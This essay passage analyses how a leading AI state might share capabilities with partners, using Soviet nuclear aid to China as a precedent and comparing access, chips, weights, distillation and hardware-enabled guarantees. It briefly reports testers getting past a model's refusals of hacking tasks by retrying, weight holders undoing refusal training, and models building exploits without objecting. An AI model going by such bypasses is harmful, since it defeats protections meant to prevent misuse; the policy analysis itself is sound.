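In October 1957 the Soviet Union secretly agreed to help China build nuclear weapons and promised it a sample bomb. Khrushchev wanted Mao's support within the communist movement. According to Kroenig, Moscow also feared an American attack on mainland China after the 1958 Taiwan Strait crisis and wanted China to be able to deter one. Between 1958 and 1960 the Soviet Union lent China key parts for a uranium enrichment plant at Lanzhou and for plutonium facilities at Jiuquan, and trained Chinese technicians.

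Relations soon worsened. In June 1959 Soviet leaders told China that they would not send the sample bomb or its technical documents, citing their talks with the United States and Britain on a nuclear test ban. In July 1960 they announced that they were recalling all their experts, around 1,400 people across Chinese industry. Many took their blueprints with them.

| Soviet help | What the Soviet Union withheld or withdrew | What China kept |
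|---|---|---|
| Weapon design | The sample bomb and its documents | Notes from lectures by Soviet weapons experts in 1958 |
| Enrichment plant at Lanzhou | Advisers and further support | A plant that it finished alone, and that produced weapons-grade uranium in January 1964 |
| Plutonium facilities at Jiuquan | Advisers and undelivered equipment | An unfinished site, where a reactor started up in 1966 |
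| Training | Further training | The people already trained |

China tested its first bomb in October 1964, a little over four years after the Soviet experts left, and a hydrogen bomb in 1967. The first bomb used uranium, where Soviet help had gone furthest. The withdrawal seems to have delayed the plutonium work more, because more of it remained. China named its bomb project 596, after the year and month of the Soviet refusal, so cutting off help may also have strengthened its determination. Nobody knows how long the first bomb would have taken with continued Soviet help, or with none.

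The Soviet Union's early nuclear help to China did not secure lasting cooperation. Within a few years China was publicly denouncing Soviet policy, and by the time the two countries' troops fought on their border in 1969, China had its own nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had withheld the sample bomb, apparently the most valuable item, but China managed without it. A supplier can plan its deliveries so that the recipient always needs the next one, but the recipient's engineers learn from each delivery, which makes withholding the rest less effective.

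The technology also spread further than Moscow intended or could have foreseen in 1957. China sent Pakistan enriched uranium, enrichment technology and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986. Pakistan, through the scientist A. Q. Khan, then passed nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea between 1987 and 2002. Kroenig observes that much of the history of proliferation can be read as a chain of such transfers.

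### What carries over to AI

Inspectors can look for nuclear material because a bomb needs a minimum amount of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or eight kilograms of plutonium, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*. But inspection has often failed. In *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, Roberts reports that the agency caught only North Korea among the violators he reviews, and warns that it couldn't be relied on to react in time if a country diverted material to a weapon. For AI, the nearest equivalents are advanced chips and the electricity they use, which inspectors could measure while a country trains a large model. Once trained, the model fits on a few hard drives, so inspectors no longer have a comparable physical quantity to measure.

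Israel and Pakistan each took years to build a weapon after France began helping them, which gave suppliers time to change their minds. Israel needed about seven years of French help before it could assemble a weapon. Pakistan first received French help in 1974 and, by most accounts, assembled its first weapon in 1990. Under American pressure, France cancelled a plutonium plant for Pakistan in 1978, before Pakistan could use it. Pakistan turned to enriching uranium instead, so the cancellation delayed the programme without ending it. An AI leader that shared training methods and chips might also have some time to react, since a partner would need months to train its own system. A leader that handed over a finished model would have almost none, because the partner could start using it the same day.

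The line between civilian and military use is clearer for nuclear technology than for AI, although it's less clear than the treaty's wording implies. Power stations mostly run on uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons in practice need at least 80%, so an inspector can tell the two apart by measuring enrichment. But the same machines can produce both, and uranium enriched to 20% has already had most of the work needed to reach weapons grade. Miller quotes a 1946 report that treated peaceful and military nuclear development as largely one industry. There is often no comparable measurement for a general AI model, because a model that helps a partner's engineers find and repair flaws in their software can also find flaws in someone else's.

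**Copying.** Nuclear help was hard to repeat because each recipient needed its own plant, materials and trained operators. Kroenig describes how inexperienced engineers struggle to keep enrichment centrifuges from spinning out of control, and how Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until its plant was working. Some of this knowledge was never written down, so even a stolen blueprint left a country years from a bomb. Training a frontier AI model also takes unwritten skill, and a partner that received only documents might struggle in the same way. But a finished model already contains the result of that skill and is easy to copy, so a leaked one could spread in an afternoon as far as nuclear technology did in the roughly forty years it took to pass from Moscow to Tripoli.

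The 1968 deal may also have been politically easier than an AI deal would be. Nuclear weapons already existed, so governments knew what they were giving up. Stafford and Trager treat this case as a simplified version of their model in which the leader has already made its breakthrough. The Soviet Union and the United States also competed for friends, so a country mistreated by one could turn to the other. A partner bargaining with an AI leader has to consider a future with nobody else to turn to.

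## Which AI capabilities can be shared early, and at what risk of spread?

A finished AI model can spread much faster than nuclear technology did, but a leader has many other things to offer, such as medicines that AI helped to discover or lessons in how to train a model. Its choice of what to share depends on what it could take back if the partner cheated, and on how soon the partner could get something similar for free.

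### From online access to know-how

GovAI's categories of resources, access and money describe what a leader gives. The table below instead orders forms of AI sharing by how hard they would be for the leader to take back, starting with the easiest. It separates the proliferation risks of a stronger rival, leaks to third parties, and misuse. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Form of sharing | Value to the partner | What the leader can withdraw | Stronger rival | Leaks | Misuse |
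|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored online access | High while it lasts | Everything, at once | Low, unless the partner copies the outputs | Low | Low, if the monitoring works |
| Rented computing power | High, since the partner can train its own models | All further use | Moderate | Moderate, through resale | Moderate |
| Finished products, such as medicines | High for health, none for AI research | Future deliveries | Very low | Very low | Very low |
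| Chips | High for several years | Repairs, updates and newer chips | High | Moderate, through smuggling | Moderate |
| Weights of a narrow model | Depends on the task | Newer versions | Low | High | Depends on the task |
| Weights of an older general model | Moderate at first, then fades | Newer versions | Low | High | Moderate at first, then fades |
| Weights of the newest general model | High at first, then fades | Newer versions | High | High | High |
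| Training know-how | Highest for a country that wants to build AI | Future lessons | Highest | Moderate, as people change jobs | Indirect |

With online access, the leader can record the partner's questions, refuse some of them, slow the service down or close the account. It can also limit the partner to an older model, or to one built for a single purpose, such as reading medical scans. If the leader hands over that model's weights instead, it loses all these controls.

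Rented computing power is nearly as easy to withdraw. Dennis and colleagues note that a provider can grant, adjust or end cloud computing as needed. Some providers rent out bare machines, which suit engineers who want to train their own models, while others offer ready-made tools for building applications. A partner that wants to keep its leverage would ask for the bare machines, while a worried leader would prefer to offer the tools. Dennis and colleagues also suggest that states could pool their computing power, much as they share the particle physics laboratory CERN. If the partner owned part of the pool and some of the machines were on its territory, the leader couldn't easily cut it off alone.

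The leader can share finished products while keeping the AI that designed them, and the partner learns little about AI from them. The leader can stop later shipments, but it can't recall a vaccine that the partner's citizens have already received, so an early stockpile has real value to the partner. However, new medicines need years of trials, so before it becomes dominant the leader would have few that only AI could have produced.

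A partner that owns its chips can keep training whatever it likes on them after a quarrel with the leader. The leader still controls repairs, software updates and newer generations, so the chips fall behind, but only over several years.

The leader loses more control when it gives away weights. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer that publishes a model's weights can never again monitor its users, ban them or withdraw the model. Giving the weights to one government is less drastic, but the leader then depends on that government's security. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't help much, because whoever holds the weights can often undo that training. Sometimes they don't even need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers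 got past the refusals by trying a few more times.

Know-how lasts longest, but the engineers who have it can move abroad. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. A partner that accepted training from the leader might lose much of the benefit if the leader's companies hired the graduates, so it would also want money for research jobs at home.

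### Why a gift the leader can withdraw is a weak payment

Chinese companies have used data centres abroad to rent advanced American chips that they weren't allowed to buy. In November 2026 the US government tightened its export controls to stop this, as President Trump prepared to meet President Xi, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). Within days, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the remote access has been curtailed" (PBS News, *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, 2026). Chips that Chinese companies had already installed in China were much harder for the US government to restrict.

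Renting, like any access the leader can cut off, is safe for the leader but weak as payment, because the partner can count on only the use it gets before the leader becomes dominant.

Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, make a similar complaint on behalf of poorer countries. They argue that sharing can leave recipients dependent, and that the United States and China offer AI partly as a form of soft power, which forces other countries to choose between suppliers. Despite earlier promises of sharing, countries that provided genetic samples for medical research usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products, including those for pandemics. Wiaterek and Snoeij think countries need bargaining power of their own. India, for instance, might use its position as OpenAI's second-largest market to demand the means to build advanced AI as well as the right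 to use it.

The leader can avoid part of the trade-off by doing work for the partner and handing over only the result. For example, it could use its best model to find flaws in the software that runs the partner's power grid, then send back the repairs. The partner keeps the repaired software whatever happens later, and the model never leaves the leader's servers. But the leader now knows where the flaws were, and the partner can't be sure that the leader reported all of them. An ally might accept this, but a rival would probably want the model itself so that it could search its own software in private.

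### How far behind are the free models?

Anyone can download an open-weight model, and many of the best ones come from Chinese companies. A partner will compare the leader's offer with these models. Closed models, which their developers keep on their own servers, are still better, and several groups have measured the gap.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, based on an index that combines many tests. This estimate may be low, because Epoch AI describes the average score gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

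In July 2026 AISI tested only hacking. One of the models was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months before it. AISI also ran longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step break-in to a corporate network that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On these, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. Through most of 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

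The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agrees with AISI's estimate of a four-month lag on short hacking tasks. But it rates GLM-5.2's overall ability level with that of a closed model from December 2025, a lag of six months. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest estimate for hacking, six to seven months, dated October 2026. An analysis on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, compares public tests with private ones that developers can't train for, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

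Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, believes that China has caught up. His case, summarized in the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, rests on Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. Kimi K3 trailed only the two newest American models in one general ranking. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly behind the newest closed models at hacking. Both findings could be correct, since a model can be close behind in coding and office work and far behind in hacking. A leader planning a transfer should therefore measure the lag in the ability it wants to share.

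### What a three-month-old model is worth

Suppose the leader gives a partner the weights of a model three months after releasing it. If freely downloadable models are four months behind the leader's, the partner gets a one-month head start over them. In general, the head start is the lag of the downloadable models minus the age of the shared model when it is transferred. The table gives the head start in months.

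| Age of the model at handover | Free models 4 months behind | Free models 6.5 months behind | Free models 8 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 6.5 | 8 |
| 1 month | 3 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 months | 1 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 6 months | None | 0.5 | 2 |

Each figure is also the longest the leader can wait between deliveries of models of the same age if it wants to keep the partner ahead of free models. With a four-month lag and three-month-old models, it would have to deliver a new one every month. A partner that broke the deal would lose its lead within a month. That suits a deal made in small steps, but a state is unlikely to give up its AI programme for a one-month head start.

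The harm from proliferation shrinks as a model ages, at the same rate as the model's value to the partner. If the partner let the three-month-old model leak, criminals would get it about a month before they could have downloaded something as good. Sharing an older model therefore doesn't by itself make the exchange better for the leader.

A model's age does reduce the risk of sharing it if people use the time to prepare. AISI argues that the lag gives defenders with access to the best closed models a chance to act before attackers have anything as strong. A leaked model can do less harm if defenders have spent three months finding and fixing flaws, but the fixes have to reach users. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published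 the fixes but hadn't yet released them in an update.

Many partners could already buy online access to the same three-month-old model. The weights mostly give them independence, since the leader can't cut them off. That independence is worth less if good free models exist. Suppose the leader's models are worth $20 billion a year to a partner and free models would be worth $16 billion. Losing access would then cost the partner $4 billion a year, so relying on the leader is less frightening, but the leader's threat to withdraw access is also weaker. Free models can be much cheaper to run. AISI paid about $85 to run one of its long simulated attacks with a leading closed model from late 2025 or early 2026. It estimates that the same amount of computing with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $1.19, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

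Weights are also of little use without chips. Kimi K3's weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters. At one byte each, a single copy would fill the memory of about 20 Nvidia H200 chips. A poor country might need thousands of chips to offer such a model to its citizens, so a gift of weights might have to come with computing power. However, smaller models catch up. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before.

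China would gain much less than an ally from an old American model, because its own companies make many of the free models. If those companies are four months behind, a three-month-old model would narrow the gap by a month. To offer China more, the leader would have to share its newest systems or its methods, which would give up much of its lead.

If China stopped its advanced research in return for regular deliveries, as in Stafford and Trager's model, Chinese companies would presumably stop producing new open-weight models, and free models would improve more slowly. The leader's deliveries would then be worth far more to China, and to any thief. The four-month lag depends on the race continuing, so a leader can't assume that a leak would still do so little harm after a deal ended the race.

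### How capability leaks

A partner with online access can train its own model to imitate the leader's by using the answers it gets, without seeing the weights. This is called distillation. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), the security firm Graphistry suggested that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 might be an illegal distillation of two American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Graphistry hasn't proved this, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. If Graphistry is right, the copying happened quickly, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June.

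Distillation may copy some abilities better than others, which The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. American companies block many dangerous answers, which could leave fewer of them to copy. That would be reassuring for a leader that offers monitored access, but it is speculation. Kimi K3 also helped testers develop attacks without objecting, so the American safeguards had not transferred with the abilities.

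A thief who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. Outsiders can't easily tell how often this happens, because a company might not notice the theft and would have reasons to keep quiet if it did. Each partner that stores a copy gives thieves another target, so the leader's own security matters less than that of its most careless partner. If each site independently has a 5% chance of losing the weights in a year, ten sites have about a 40% chance of at least one theft.

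The United States is investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that used advanced American chips to sell computing power to Chinese firms, according to DT Next's *US treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Treasury Secretary Bessent has publicly complained about the "leakage" of chips to China and blamed the Commerce Department for acting slowly against Megaspeed. He said several leaders in the administration had long wanted restrictions, according to International Business Times' *Bessent Says Jensen Huang Never Came Up in Trump's China Talks*. So a leader can lose control of chips through a company in a friendly country, and because of disagreements within its own government.

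### What leaders were sharing by late 2026

By 11 May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the export or transfer of 879,868 advanced chips to companies with Chinese ties. That was about a quarter of the 3.4 million that Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell, according to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The chips were Nvidia's H200, the strongest it may sell to China, and AMD's rough equivalent. At around $30,000 each, they would be worth about $26 billion.

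Few of the H200 chips approved for export to China seem to have arrived. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that in July a Commerce Department official told Congress only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 to China, although it still had approval. Only chips that have arrived would count as an early transfer, because a licence to buy them is just a promise.

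The United States asked for money and security conditions in return for the chips. When Trump announced the H200 policy in December 2025, he said the government would take a quarter of the revenue. He didn't ask China to limit its AI research, so China was buying the chips without giving up any leverage.

American deals in the Gulf come closer to an exchange. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those it built at home with American chips, and to tighten its rules against passing on American technology. That November the Commerce Department approved sales equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each to one company in the Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, provided that they met security and reporting requirements. Neither country could seriously threaten the American lead, so Washington mostly gained investment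 and an advantage over Chinese suppliers. Washington can't easily recover chips that are already running in Abu Dhabi, though it can refuse further licences.

In July 2025 Trump also ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, including chips, cloud services, models and applications. Dennis and colleagues had already noted that officials in his administration wanted American AI abroad to counter rivals' influence in emerging markets. Customers pay for these packages, so only the government's help with financing is a transfer. American companies can withdraw the parts that run on their own servers, which would worry a buyer of the whole package more than a buyer of chips alone.

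**Allies and hacking models.** Some close allies can study closed models that would be dangerous if they spread. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the leading models' hacking abilities since 2023. In April 2026 it found that two closed American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. The tests gave Britain an early warning that it could pass on to its own defenders, and gave the companies an outside check. The companies can end the access whenever they like. This is a small example of how monitored access can help an ally, but Britain didn't have to give up any leverage to get it.

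China is behind in the AI race, and its companies ask for the least in return for their open-weight models. Epoch AI lists several, including Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5, as free for anyone to use without restriction. Nobody can withdraw them, so a country that adopts one doesn't have to trust Beijing to keep supplying it, but does have to trust that the model contains nothing hidden and that newer versions will also be free. These releases make American offers to other countries less valuable and reduce those countries' dependence on the United States.

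In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They planned to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*. Sharing testing methods would help China make its models safer without making them much stronger, although a good test for dangerous abilities could also help someone bring those abilities out.

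When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Bessent announced this on television, and no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. None of the results he described offered China technology in exchange for restraint. The main change that week to China's access to technology was a reduction, through the new limit on rented chips.

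### Chips that enforce the terms

A leader could more easily compensate partners with technology if the chips could enforce the deal on both sides. Aarne and Petrie's *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes adding a second processor to each AI chip that would monitor what the chip does, prove this to inspectors and, in some versions, block work that breaks the rules. A sealed enclosure would disable the device if anyone tampered with it.

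In an early transfer, the leader might ship 100,000 such chips to the partner, along with an encrypted copy of a recent model that only these chips can decrypt. The partner could run the model on them as much as it liked, but the chips would block the training of any new model above an agreed size. They would also need a new licence every month, which an international body would issue as long as the partner kept the deal. If the partner copied the model onto an ordinary computer, it couldn't use the copy. If the leader became dominant, it couldn't cut the partner off alone, because it wouldn't issue the licences.

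The partner has to trust the licensing mechanism. Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might hide a flaw in it and use that flaw to restrict the other's chips. They suggest that the two sides could examine an existing design together or create a new one, justifying each choice to the other. If they couldn't cooperate that closely, each could make its own version of the second processor, and the device would shut down if the two versions disagreed. Duplicating the parts might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of a chip's price, which they think is bearable. A partner would also want a guarantee that the chips keep working if the licensing body falls under the leader's control, but this would make it harder to punish the partner for cheating.

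Inspectors would also have to watch the factories and test some finished chips. If they test one in every thousand, and someone has secretly altered n chips, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

For 1,000 altered chips this is 63%, and for 5,000 it is more than 99%, so a rival couldn't easily build a large secret data centre this way. For ten chips it is only 1%, and a thief might need to break into just one device to extract the model stored on it. Hardware limits are therefore better suited to controlling how much computing power a partner uses than to protecting the newest model from theft.

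As of April 2025 this was still a proposal. It would need a design that rival governments trust, supervision of the factories, and a registry of chips and data centres. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread fairly quickly, but that very high assurance would take longer and the earliest versions may not aim to satisfy rival states. Simpler tools are closer to use. In late 2025 Nvidia built optional software that can indicate which country a chip is in. This could expose some smuggling but wouldn't stop a partner from using its chips to train a forbidden model.

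Chips already in use are a further problem because they have no second processor. Every H200 that reaches China and every chip the Gulf states install adds to a stock of unrestricted computing power that a later deal would have to register or replace.
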